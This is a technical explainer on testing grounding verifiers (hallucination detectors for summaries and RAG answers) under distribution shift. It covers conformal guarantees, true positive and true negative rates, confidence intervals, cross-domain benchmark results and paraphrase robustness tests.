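# Grounding verifiers under distribution shift: testing whether their accuracy and statistical guarantees still hold

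## What a grounding verifier does and what its guarantee covers

A grounding verifier is a model that takes a source document and a claim and scores how well the document supports the claim. Developers use verifiers to check the output of systems that write from documents, such as summarizers or chatbots that retrieve passages and then answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Verifiers are still needed even though language models have improved. Vectara's leaderboard measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarize a document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the latest releases from four large developers, including OpenAI and Google, did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases.

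A claim is supported if all of its content follows from the source document. Any other claim is unsupported, even if it is true. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of the public verifier benchmark LLM-AggreFact, uses the term "grounded factuality" for support.

A verifier usually comes with two kinds of number. The first is its accuracy on a benchmark, a collection of document-claim pairs that people have labelled. The second is a statistical bound from conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to choose a cutoff so that, with a stated probability, no unsupported claim gets through. Both numbers come from particular data, so someone who wants to run the verifier on contracts or patient records needs to know how well each number holds for those documents.

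### From an answer to a verdict

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) includes a training passage about a migrant caravan. Shortened, it contains these facts: more than 5,000 people from the caravan have set up camp at the Tijuana Stadium; recent renovations doubled the stadium's seating capacity; before the renovations it held 1,500 spectators. Suppose a language model writes this answer from the passage: "More than 5,000 members of the caravan are staying at the Tijuana Stadium. It has a capacity of 3,000. The city opened it to them on Monday."

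The pipeline first splits the answer into claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to break each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. Tang and colleagues check whole sentences instead, because finer splitting multiplied the cost by two to four without consistently improving accuracy. In this example, both methods give the same three claims, but "it" needs to be replaced with "the Tijuana Stadium" because the verifier receives each claim without the others.

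Next the verifier scores each claim against the passage on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, the scores are 0.97, 0.71 and 0.04 (invented numbers). With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. The rejection is correct even if the city did open the stadium on Monday, because the passage contains nothing about who opened it or when.

The verifier must combine two sentences and double 1,500 to confirm that the passage supports the second claim. An operator who raises the threshold to 0.8 to be safer rejects this claim even though it is supported. Tang and colleagues use 0.5 because it is the midpoint of the score range, which reflects neither the documents at hand nor the error rate the operator can tolerate. How to handle a rejected claim is a separate choice. Some systems flag it for a person, while a conformal filter deletes it and returns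 the rest.

### The main designs and what they learned from

One common design reuses an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Chen and colleagues test two kinds. Their sentence-level model was trained on MNLI, a large set of short text pairs, and compares the claim with each sentence of the source separately. It would probably miss the stadium's capacity, since no single sentence contains it. Their document-level model was trained on DocNLI, which pairs longer passages with statements, and reads the whole source at once.

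Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, work between those two scales. They split the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, run an entailment model on every piece, and subtract the highest contradiction score from the highest support score. A result near zero means that the source doesn't address the claim, and a negative result means that some piece of it contradicts the claim. Their model was trained on MNLI, ANLI and three similar datasets. Tang and colleagues object that MNLI and ANLI are less complex than the text language models write, where one sentence may contain several facts whose evidence lies in different places.

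MiniCheck is a checker fine-tuned on pairs of documents and claims. Its best-performing version was trained on 35,000 examples, 21,000 from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic. For half of the synthetic examples, GPT-4 wrote documents around about 400 claims from Wikipedia, spreading the evidence for each fact over two sentences. Removing one of the two sentences left the claim unsupported. The other half started from about 300 real news articles, which GPT-4 summarized piece by piece. The training data is all in English, and its documents average fewer than 200 words, while the cited web pages in ClaimVerify, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, average more than 1,800. For long sources, MiniCheck splits the text into chunks of about 500 words and takes the highest chunk score.

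*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents a verifier that labels each token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer as supported or not, so it needs no list of claims. It joins neighbouring tokens with a hallucination probability above 0.5 into a span. In the stadium answer, it would ideally mark the final sentence. It was trained only on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 annotated answers: replies to search questions, reviews of businesses listed on Yelp, and summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama-2 models wrote the answers, so the collection contains only errors made by models from 2023. Later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic, using training errors that a language model was prompted to produce.

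The last design is a general language model with a prompt. *ThinknCheck* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document", and to give a short chain of reasoning before answering yes or no. The "decision models" of 2026 are similar, but they answer a typed question with a probability instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson found them in the top five places of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November.

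A verifier's training data determines which inputs are unfamiliar to it. For MiniCheck or LettuceDetect, an operator can list them: long sources, other languages, legal or clinical prose, and text with the patterns typical of newer language models. Nobody outside the company can make such a list for a commercial model. The labels of LLM-AggreFact's test set are also public, and Hobbs and Hinson concede that they cannot rule out that the commercial models they used were trained on these labels. If they were, a high score could partly reflect memorization.

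### Counting the errors

A verifier can go wrong in two directions, and one number rarely shows both. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a verifier, ran a commercial decision model that they call Reader A on 558 news summaries with human labels. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 488 | 13 | 501 |
| Unsupported | 36 | 21 | 57 |

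The true positive rate (TPR), the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, is 97.4% here (488/501). The true negative rate (TNR), the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, is 36.8% (21/57). Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 67.1%.

Plain accuracy is far higher, at 91% (509 of 558 verdicts correct), but a program that accepts everything would reach 90% on these summaries because so few are unsupported. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy because that program would score only 50% on it, the same as flipping a coin.

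Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a verifier makes more often. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor of MiniCheck, on a set of answers to specialists' questions. The two had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo had a TPR of 68% and a TNR of 53%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse. In use, GPT-4-turbo would accept more unsupported claims, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would reject more supported ones. Anyone who considers one of these errors worse than the other therefore needs both rates.

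A reader of the filtered text probably cares most about the share of accepted claims that are unsupported, which in the table is 36 out of 524, or about 7%. This share depends on the two rates and on how many of the incoming claims are unsupported.

### A measurement and a theorem

A benchmark score is measured on past data and has sampling error. On the same 558 summaries, GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, with a 95% interval from 69.8% to 83.0%. The interval is wide because the sample contains only 57 unsupported claims. It accounts for chance in which summaries were sampled, but not for how accuracy might change on a different kind of document. Godbole and Jia found that verifiers do not transfer consistently from one dataset to another, and they urge users to check a sample by hand in each new domain.

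A conformal bound is a theorem with a premise. In the form that Chen and colleagues give it, the operator picks an error level α, the calibration procedure picks a threshold, and the result is

P(every claim that the filter keeps is factual) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no bad claim. The theorem requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It requires no assumption about the subject matter or how the scores are distributed.

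Each of 99 calibration answers and one new answer has a lowest threshold that would remove all its bad claims. If the 100 answers are exchangeable, the new answer's threshold is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 10 in 100 chance of being among the ten highest (ignoring ties). Conformal calibration uses this rank argument to set the filtering threshold. Drawing the calibration answers at random from the same stream as the later answers makes them exchangeable, provided the stream does not change. Calibrating on news summaries and then filtering medical reports violates exchangeability, because a medical report would still be recognizable if it were shuffled in with the summaries.

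The argument for the bound does not require an accurate verifier. If the verifier's scores are useless, the bound is still valid, but the filter deletes nearly every claim, because an answer with no claims left counts as free of errors. A valid bound is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. More important in practice, accuracy does not preserve the bound once the premise fails, so even a top leaderboard score does not show that the bound holds.

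Even where the premise holds, the bound covers less than its wording may suggest. The probability is an average over answers, so a filter can reach 90% overall with 98% on easy subjects and 70% on hard ones. "Factual" is defined by the labels in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues used labels from a language model, gpt-5-nano, and compared them with human labels. Strictly speaking, their bound therefore concerns gpt-5-nano's labels.

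### How the inputs can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train, test or calibrate a verifier and the data it is applied to. The common kinds of shift harm a verifier in different ways.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the same input would still get the same label. For example, an operator might calibrate a verifier on news summaries and then use it on summaries of city council meetings. A careful reader would judge support the same way in both, but the verifier may handle transcribed speech worse than edited prose, so its TPR and TNR can both change.

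Prevalence shift is a change in the share of claims that are unsupported. In LLM-AggreFact, that share is 10% for the CNN summaries in the table above and 49% for AggreFact-XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. If Reader A kept the same TPR and TNR at the higher share, its balanced accuracy would stay at 67.1%, but the unsupported share of the claims it accepts would rise from 7% to about 38%. Real shifts seldom change prevalence alone. On the XSum summaries, Reader A rejects 75% of unsupported claims and accepts only 77% of supported ones, so about 24% of the claims it accepts are unsupported, which is still more than three times the CNN figure.

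Concept shift changes the relation between input and label. Several of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact originally had a middle category for partial support, which Tang and colleagues counted as unsupported when they merged the datasets. An editor might reasonably accept a partly supported sentence, but a company preparing a filing for a drug regulator could not. The document and claim are the same in both cases and only the correct verdict differs, so unlabelled text cannot reveal the change, and someone has to label examples by the new standard.

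Changing the model that writes the answers also changes the claims, but this is easy to overlook because the questions and documents stay the same. A newer model may paraphrase more heavily, combine distant parts of the source, or make fewer and subtler errors, which amounts to covariate and prevalence shift at once. Chen and colleagues list a change of model among the things that break exchangeability, along with a change to the parser that splits answers into claims. For an operator who upgrades the writing model every few months, this is likely to be the most frequent shift.

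The scores can change even when the documents, claims and labels do not. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small language models under one setting and ran them under another, changing only the temperature (which controls how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities) and the numerical precision of the weights. On a multiple-choice exam with a target of 90%, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched and 63.9% when they did not. Other mismatches did little harm, and some raised coverage above the target. These were not document-checking tasks, so the size of the drop may not carry over to verifiers. The mechanism should still apply, because a conformal threshold is a cutoff on the scores and both settings change how spread out the scores are. An operator who rents a verifier from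 a commercial provider may not learn that such a setting has changed.

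## Testing a verifier on a new domain

An operator who moves a verifier to new documents can measure its TPR and TNR there directly. The operator samples claims from the system in use, has people who know the field label them, and compares those labels with the verifier's verdicts. Most misleading results come from the sampling and labeling.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The claims should come from the system's own logs, as the splitter produced them, each with the document that the verifier received. Hand-written test cases contain only the errors that their author thought of. The claims should also be sampled at random from all those in the logs. Checking only rejected claims takes less work and shows how many rejections were mistaken, but it leaves out the unsupported claims that the verifier accepted, which are needed to calculate the TNR.

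If the system retrieves its documents, a wrong verdict may come from a bad passage rather than a bad verifier. *FinGround* (2026), a study of verification in financial reports, separates these two sources of error by giving every system the same retrieved passages. It also splits the data so that no question or document appears in both training and test sets. An operator who tunes anything on local data needs the same split, because two claims about one annual report are easy or hard for many of the same reasons.

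Running a verifier costs far less than collecting the expert labels needed to test it. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports running GPT-5.4 on 677 medical claims, each paired with evidence from four retrievers. The 2,708 requests cost $15.19, or about half a cent each. One label per claim is often not enough. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators in two rounds to build TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers written from retrieved documents. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and a pair who agreed were right 89% of the time. In the first round of labelling, the team collected two labels per sentence and added more, up to six, when the annotators disagreed. *FinGround* used three financial experts on 1,200 examples and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.83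 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

Experts may accept a claim because they know it is true, even if the document doesn't support it. They should have written instructions to judge claims only against the document, with a rule for labeling partial support.

Labels from a language model can badly inflate a verifier's score. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a detector made by prompting a language model with three worked examples. Its F1 (explained below) was 92.9% against labels from a language model but 69.2% against human labels. The two sets of labels agreed only about 75% of the time, and the detector shared many of the labeling model's mistakes.

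### From counts to an interval

Suppose a hospital samples 300 claims from its summaries of patient records, and its clinicians find 240 supported and 60 unsupported. The verifier accepts 216 of the 240 and rejects 45 of the 60. Its TPR is 90% and its TNR is 75%. (The counts are invented.)

A standard way to put an interval around such a rate is the Wilson formula. For an observed rate p from n claims, the 95% interval is

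[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the TNR, p is 0.75 and n is 60, because the TNR is calculated only on unsupported claims. The term z²/2n is 0.032 and the denominator is 1.064, so the centre is (0.75 + 0.032)/1.064 = 0.735. The half-width is 0.107, which gives an interval from 63% to 84%. The interval for the TPR, calculated on 240 supported claims, is 86% to 93%.

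A sample of 300 therefore estimates the TPR much more precisely than the TNR, which is usually the rate that matters for safety. Halving the width of the TNR's interval takes about four times as many unsupported claims, which here means labelling roughly 1,200 claims in all, or 4,800 if only 5% of claims were unsupported.

The formula also assumes that the claims are independent. Claims from one answer often fail together, for instance when the writing model misread a table, and then the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The usual remedy is to resample whole answers many times, recompute the TNR each time, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results.

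Breaking the results down by task or by writing model makes the groups smaller still. If 15 of the 60 unsupported claims came from a newly installed writing model and the verifier rejected 12 of them, its TNR on that model's claims would be 80%, with an interval from 55% to 93%. An operator who needs a separate figure for each model has to base the sample size on the smallest group.

When errors are rare, filtering for suspicious answers can reduce the amount of labelling needed. For TRIVIA+, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for questions where a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This filter raised the share of errors but could have favoured obvious ones. When they checked, detectors' ability to rank answers varied little with the amount of overlap. A filtered sample cannot be used to estimate how common errors are in the incoming stream, so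 the operator also needs a small random sample.

### What the rates mean for a reader

If π is the share of incoming claims that are unsupported, then the unsupported share of the accepted claims is

π(1 − TNR) / [π(1 − TNR) + (1 − π)TPR].

The table applies the hospital's rates, a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 75%, to 1,000 claims at two values of π.

| Unsupported claims coming in | Supported, accepted | Unsupported, accepted | Unsupported share of accepted | Supported share of rejected |
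|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 25 | 3% | 55% (90 of 165) |
| 40% | 540 | 100 | 16% | 17% (60 of 360) |

The verifier is equally good in both rows, but the accepted text contains five times as many errors in the second. Reviewing the rejected claims is much less useful in the first row, where more than half of the rejections are mistaken. Uncertainty about the TNR also makes the second row's 16% error rate in accepted text uncertain. Across the TNR's interval of 63% to 84%, that rate could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to a fifth.

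Some published transfer results mostly reflect how common errors are in each subject area. *HalluScan* (2026) compares six detection methods by setting a threshold in one area and applying it in another. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors flagged). Thresholds from areas with many errors reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such areas but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. *HalluScan* attributes this pattern to the error frequencies and not to the methods. In the scientific set, 93% of answers contained an error (186 of 200), against 2.5% in the commonsense set (5 of 200). A detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific set and 0.05 on the commonsense set. TPR and TNR don't depend on error frequency in this way, which is a good reason to report them instead of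 F1.

### How far the two rates move

Godbole and Jia give the most detailed evidence of how much the rates could change from one kind of text to another. They ran GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark has 11 datasets, and they split one of them, RAGTruth, into its four sources, which makes 14. Every verifier used a threshold of 0.5. The table converts their published error rates for the two best verifiers on six of the datasets.

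| Dataset | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B TPR | TNR | GPT-4-turbo TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (whole news summaries) | 94.0% | 30.5% | 97.8% | 28.8% |
| RAGTruth-CNN/DM (sentences from news summaries) | 93.5% | 63.1% | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of interviews) | 91.6% | 52.5% | 96.3% | 40.7% |
| RAGTruth-Yelp (descriptions of businesses) | 80.8% | 82.4% | 92.6% | 76.9% |
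| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT answers) | 64.7% | 90.7% | 74.4% | 85.5% |
| ExpertQA (answers to specialists' questions) | 53.2% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejects nine in ten unsupported claims on one dataset and three in ten on AggreFact-CNN. Small samples don't explain this difference. The verifier rejected 18 of only 59 unsupported summaries in this split of AggreFact-CNN, but the 95% interval for that rate (20% to 43%) is still far below the rates on most of the other datasets. For both verifiers, the TPR and TNR differ by more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 datasets. The TNR is usually lower than the TPR, by more than 10 points on 9 of the 14.

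Subject matter is only part of the reason. The first two rows of the table both concern articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, yet the TNR in the second row is about twice as high. The summaries in AggreFact-CNN were written by older summarization systems such as BART and T5, and each label covers a whole summary of about three sentences. RAGTruth uses summaries from newer language models and labels each sentence separately. Knowing that the new domain is news is therefore not enough to predict the TNR.

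These verifiers date from 2024. Newer ones score higher on average, but the weakness on CNN summaries has persisted into 2026, as Reader A's TNR of 36.8% shows.

The rates also vary within a dataset depending on which model wrote the text. For each writing model, Godbole and Jia publish the share of sentences that people labelled unsupported and the share that each verifier rejected, which together set limits on the verifier's TPR. On RAGTruth's web-search questions, people found 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's sentences unsupported, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 26.2%. Even if it caught every unsupported sentence, at least 22.6% of all the sentences were supported but rejected, so its TPR on this model's answers was at most 77%. For GPT-4's answers to web-search questions, people found 0.6% of sentences unsupported and the verifier rejected 4.3%, so its TPR was 95% or more. The verifier's overall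 TPR on this dataset, 81%, is therefore too high for Llama-2-70B's answers and too low for GPT-4's.

The split is even wider in ExpertQA, where GPT-4 wrote both sets of answers. When GPT-4 answered from passages that a web search had already found, the verifier's TPR was at least 81%. When GPT-4 answered first and the system searched for supporting passages afterwards, the TPR was at most 32%. This difference probably explains much of the low TPR in the table. The labels may be partly at fault, since a specialist can judge an answer sound even when the attached passage leaves something out. Godbole and Jia mention a possible flaw in such datasets, that annotators and verifiers could see different information. Either way, an operator should treat a change in how the system finds its evidence as a new domain.

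The ExpertQA row is also the earlier example of two verifiers with nearly equal balanced accuracy and opposite errors. Verifiers with equal scores may also reject different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between their two best verifiers' rejections by dividing the number of claims that both rejected by the number that at least one rejected. If each rejects 90 claims and they share 60, the overlap is 60 out of 120, or 50%. The measured overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9, and it was lower where unsupported claims were rare. A team that uses one verifier's rejections to find its writing model's errors would therefore study a rather different set of errors if it switched to the other. Running both and having people label the disagreements is an easy way to find difficult cases, but those cases can't replace the random sample when estimating the rates.

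### Prompted and natural errors

A verifier can also perform worse than its benchmark score suggests on a familiar subject, because the benchmark's errors were easier to detect than real ones. Collecting natural errors is slow, so some benchmarks use wrong answers that a language model was prompted to write. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, for example, half of the 20,000 examples are wrong answers written by GPT-3.5-turbo.

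Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a detector on HaluEval, on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and on TRIVIA+. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain errors that models made while trying to answer correctly. The detector's F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. (A figure caption in the same paper gives the range for natural errors as 66–69%.)

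Since F1 depends on the mix of examples, part of the gap might come from the different shares of errors. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to recover both rates, treating an answer without an error as supported:

| Dataset | Errors | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 91% | 70% | 81% |
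| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 70% | 77% | 74% |

The gap remains after the conversion, which also shows that the detector does worse on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth. Its F1 scores on the two are nearly equal despite this because errors are about twice as common in the TRIVIA+ test set.

The likely explanation is that a model told to write a wrong answer writes in a recognizable style. In a plot of numerical representations of the answers from an entailment model, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a group apart from the right ones, while the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with correct answers. A detector can learn such a style through fine-tuning without getting any better at comparing a claim with a source. A prompted general language model, which had no chance to learn the style, scored 82.5% on HaluEval, 17 points below the fine-tuned detector. The prompted model scored 61.7% on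 RAGTruth, five points behind the detector, and 69.4% on TRIVIA+, three points ahead. A large lead on HaluEval is therefore a poor guide to which verifier will do better on natural errors.

The comparison doesn't measure how well a detector transfers to another dataset, because the team trained a fresh detector on each one. HaluEval's sources are also much shorter than TRIVIA+'s, with a median of 321 characters against 2,800, so some of the difference in scores must be due to length. But scores were also low on RAGTruth, whose sources run to about 1,200 characters, which suggests that length is not the main cause. Scores on held-out synthetic errors are also weak evidence of how a verifier trained on such errors, as MiniCheck partly was, will perform in a live system.

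### Tests across domains

Several recent studies train or choose a system on one dataset and test it on another. Few of them test a verifier by itself, though they are often cited as evidence that verifiers fail outside their domain.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) compared nine systems on four datasets. The systems search a collection for evidence, then decide whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, scored 70.0 on SciFact, where experts wrote claims about biomedical abstracts. On ClimateCheck, where systems check social-media posts about the climate against 394,269 scientific abstracts, it scored 31.5, slightly below the 32.8 for random guessing.

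This drop reflects the whole pipeline more than the verifier, because search is much harder on ClimateCheck. When the team gave two Llama models the correct evidence instead of search results, their accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. With search results on ClimateCheck, the smaller model did 24 points worse than with no evidence, and the larger did 19 points worse. There is no such test of Sanctuary with the correct evidence, so it is unclear how much of its drop comes from the verdict stage. The team also found that Sanctuary and the competition's winner often wrongly judged the evidence insufficient when a post restated a scientific finding in informal words, so wording may matter more than topic here. Sanctuary did no worse on the six climate claims in AVeriTeC, a dataset of political and web claims, than on the rest, but six claims are too few to show much.

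The best systems on ClimateCheck were simple classifiers that learned only from the wording of the claims and never saw any evidence. They scored 57 to 61. Without evidence they couldn't verify anything, so some of the labels must be predictable from the wording. An operator can run the same check on a local test set by training a basic classifier on the claims without their documents. If that classifier does much better than guessing, a high score for the verifier may come from the same shortcut.

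Label quality limits these comparisons too. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models recheck 40 apparent errors, and both models classified 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable. The team treats differences of less than about five points as noise.

*The Energy of Falsehood* (Gautam, Talreja and Jha, 2026) reports an experiment in which an entailment model received no source document and instead compared each claim with the sentence "This is a true statement." The model's AUROC fell from 0.710 on FEVER, a set of simple claims about Wikipedia content, to 0.525 on HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several articles. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen good claim above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The drop shows that judging truth from a claim's wording alone transfers badly, but it has no bearing on a verifier that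 reads a source.

Some detectors read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. *CHORD* (2026) includes a small pilot that tested three such methods on three models of about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. Each detector worked well on the model whose activations it was trained on, but its accuracy was nearly random on the other two. The test questions came from the same pool throughout, so the drop came from the change of model rather than a change of domain. This is unsurprising, since separately trained models need not store the same information in the same places. An operator must therefore retrain such a detector whenever the writing model changes. Subject matter also affects performance. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), detectors of this kind averaged an AUROC of 0.783 when trained and tested on the same domain,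 but only 0.585 on finding vulnerabilities in program code.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better results with detectors that don't depend on the writing model, because they read the activations of a separate observer model as it processes the text. The probes were trained only on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval. Across four observer models, their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue, and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarization. For three of the observer models, the question answering score was higher than the score on RAGTruth. The summarization scores were 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth, even though RAGTruth contains many summaries.

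The question-answering result shows transfer, since the probes were not trained on HaluEval. But HaluEval's wrong answers were written by a model prompted to produce them, and the higher score suggests that these data were easier. The drop on summarization is harder to dismiss because the probes had been trained on that task. Training on a task evidently doesn't ensure that performance will hold on new data.

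Published results for specialist fields seldom include both the TPR and the TNR. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing medical guidelines, compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on 200 claim-reference pairs with the majority vote of three senior medical experts. It reports a precision of 87.3%, a recall of 85.6% and a kappa of 0.79. If "supported" is the positive label, the recall is the TPR, and about 13% of the pairs that GPT-4.1 accepted lacked support. *MedProbeBench* treats this as good enough for automated scoring, but a hospital might not. A hospital would also want the TNR, because the 13% would change with the share of unsupported claims in its own records.

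A field-specific test is most useful when it includes an alternative to the current verifier. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) compares seven public verifiers, including MiniCheck and LettuceDetect, as well as verifiers trained from general models and from BiomedBERT, a model built on biomedical text. An operator with a few hundred labelled claims can do a smaller version of this by running two or three public verifiers on the same claims. Because the claims are the same, the comparison should focus on those where two verifiers disagree. If one verifier is right on 20 of these and the other on 6, that is fairly strong evidence that the first is more accurate, even when the separate confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap.

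## Testing how wording changes the verdict

The TPR and TNR from a local sample describe the verifier's accuracy on claims worded like those in the sample. If the operator installs a new writing model or asks for plainer language, the same facts will be worded differently, but a dependable verifier should still give the same verdicts. To test this, the operator rewrites a set of labelled claims without changing their meaning, scores them again, and counts how many verdicts change at the threshold in use.

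### Counting flips

The test should pair each reworded claim with its original document, because rewording can also keep a search from finding the right documents. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a search found 90.0% of the relevant documents for formal claims, but only 72.2% after the claims were rewritten as casual speech.

Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right need separate counts, because they can offset each other and leave accuracy level while many verdicts change. Rejecting a supported claim that was previously accepted lowers the TPR, and accepting an unsupported claim that was previously rejected lowers the TNR. The reverse flips raise these rates. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of question answering, reports both how often a paraphrase turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right.

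The flip rate also depends on how many rewrites each claim gets. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models on questions about medical images, counts a flip if any paraphrase changes the answer. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of flipping a verdict, one rewrite per claim would give a flip rate of 5% and five would give 23%. Verifiers that sample their answers at random can change their verdict even on identical text, and scoring the unchanged claims twice helps show how many flips occur without rewording.

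Published studies often report the change in average score instead of flips, which can be misleading. Here are invented scores from two verifiers on the same four supported claims:

| Claim | Verifier A, original | Verifier A, rewritten | Verifier B, original | Verifier B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
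| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

At a threshold of 0.5, none of verifier A's verdicts change, although its average score falls by 0.20. All four of verifier B's verdicts flip, although its average stays at exactly 0.50. Averaging the absolute changes doesn't reveal B's flips either, because its changes average only 0.07. At a threshold of 0.8, all of A's verdicts flip and none of B's do. A flip rate measured at someone else's threshold is therefore weak evidence of how often verdicts will flip in one's own system.

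### Seven rewrites of long summaries

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) is the broadest test of rewording so far. It used human-written summaries of science fiction stories (260), European Court of Human Rights judgments (351) and computer science papers (100). GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, narrowing its vocabulary, condensing it, adding logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

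They then scored all the versions with six verifiers. MiniCheck was the 7-billion-parameter version that Godbole and Jia also tested. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv both apply an entailment model to pairs of sentences but differ in how they combine the results. AlignScore was trained on a mixture of entailment, question-answering and summarization data, and UniEval treats the check as a yes-or-no question. BARTScore measures how likely a summarization model would be to produce the summary from the source. A summary's score is the average of its sentence scores.

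These are the mean scores on the legal summaries for four of the rewrites:

| Verifier | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Condensed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
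| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores both fall by roughly a third or slightly less when GPT-4o paraphrases a legal summary. On fiction and science, paraphrasing lowers the average AlignScore by only 0.01 to 0.02, but those averages start at about 0.2, so they have little room to fall. Condensing the fiction summaries lowers the average more, from 0.18 to 0.11.

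Most of the rewrites barely change MiniCheck's average score, but negation cuts it by 52% in law, 46% in fiction (from 0.56 to 0.30) and 41% in science (from 0.32 to 0.19). Much of the extra drop in law comes from a higher starting score. The losses in fiction and science cast doubt on Mujahid and colleagues' suggestion that MiniCheck may be poorly suited to legal text. Negation cuts UniEval's score by more than half on all three datasets.

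None of these figures measures how often a verdict flips. The study also reports the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, and by that measure AlignScore is the least stable verifier on legal text, followed by SummaC-ZS. Several of SummaC-ZS's ordinary averages barely change, which suggests that increases on some summaries cancel out decreases on others.

### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

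A lower score is a mistake only if the rewritten text is still supported. GPT-4o was told to preserve the meaning but may not have done so. Mujahid and colleagues therefore used an entailment model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary and flag contradictions.

For six of the seven rewrites, the model flagged between 0.1% and 5.2% of sentences, depending on the dataset. It flagged 0.4% in the paraphrased legal summaries, so reversed statements are unlikely to explain AlignScore's drop there. This is the study's most convincing evidence of oversensitivity. The check could still miss smaller changes. A rewrite can add an unsupported detail without contradicting the original summary, and the check never compares rewrites with the source.

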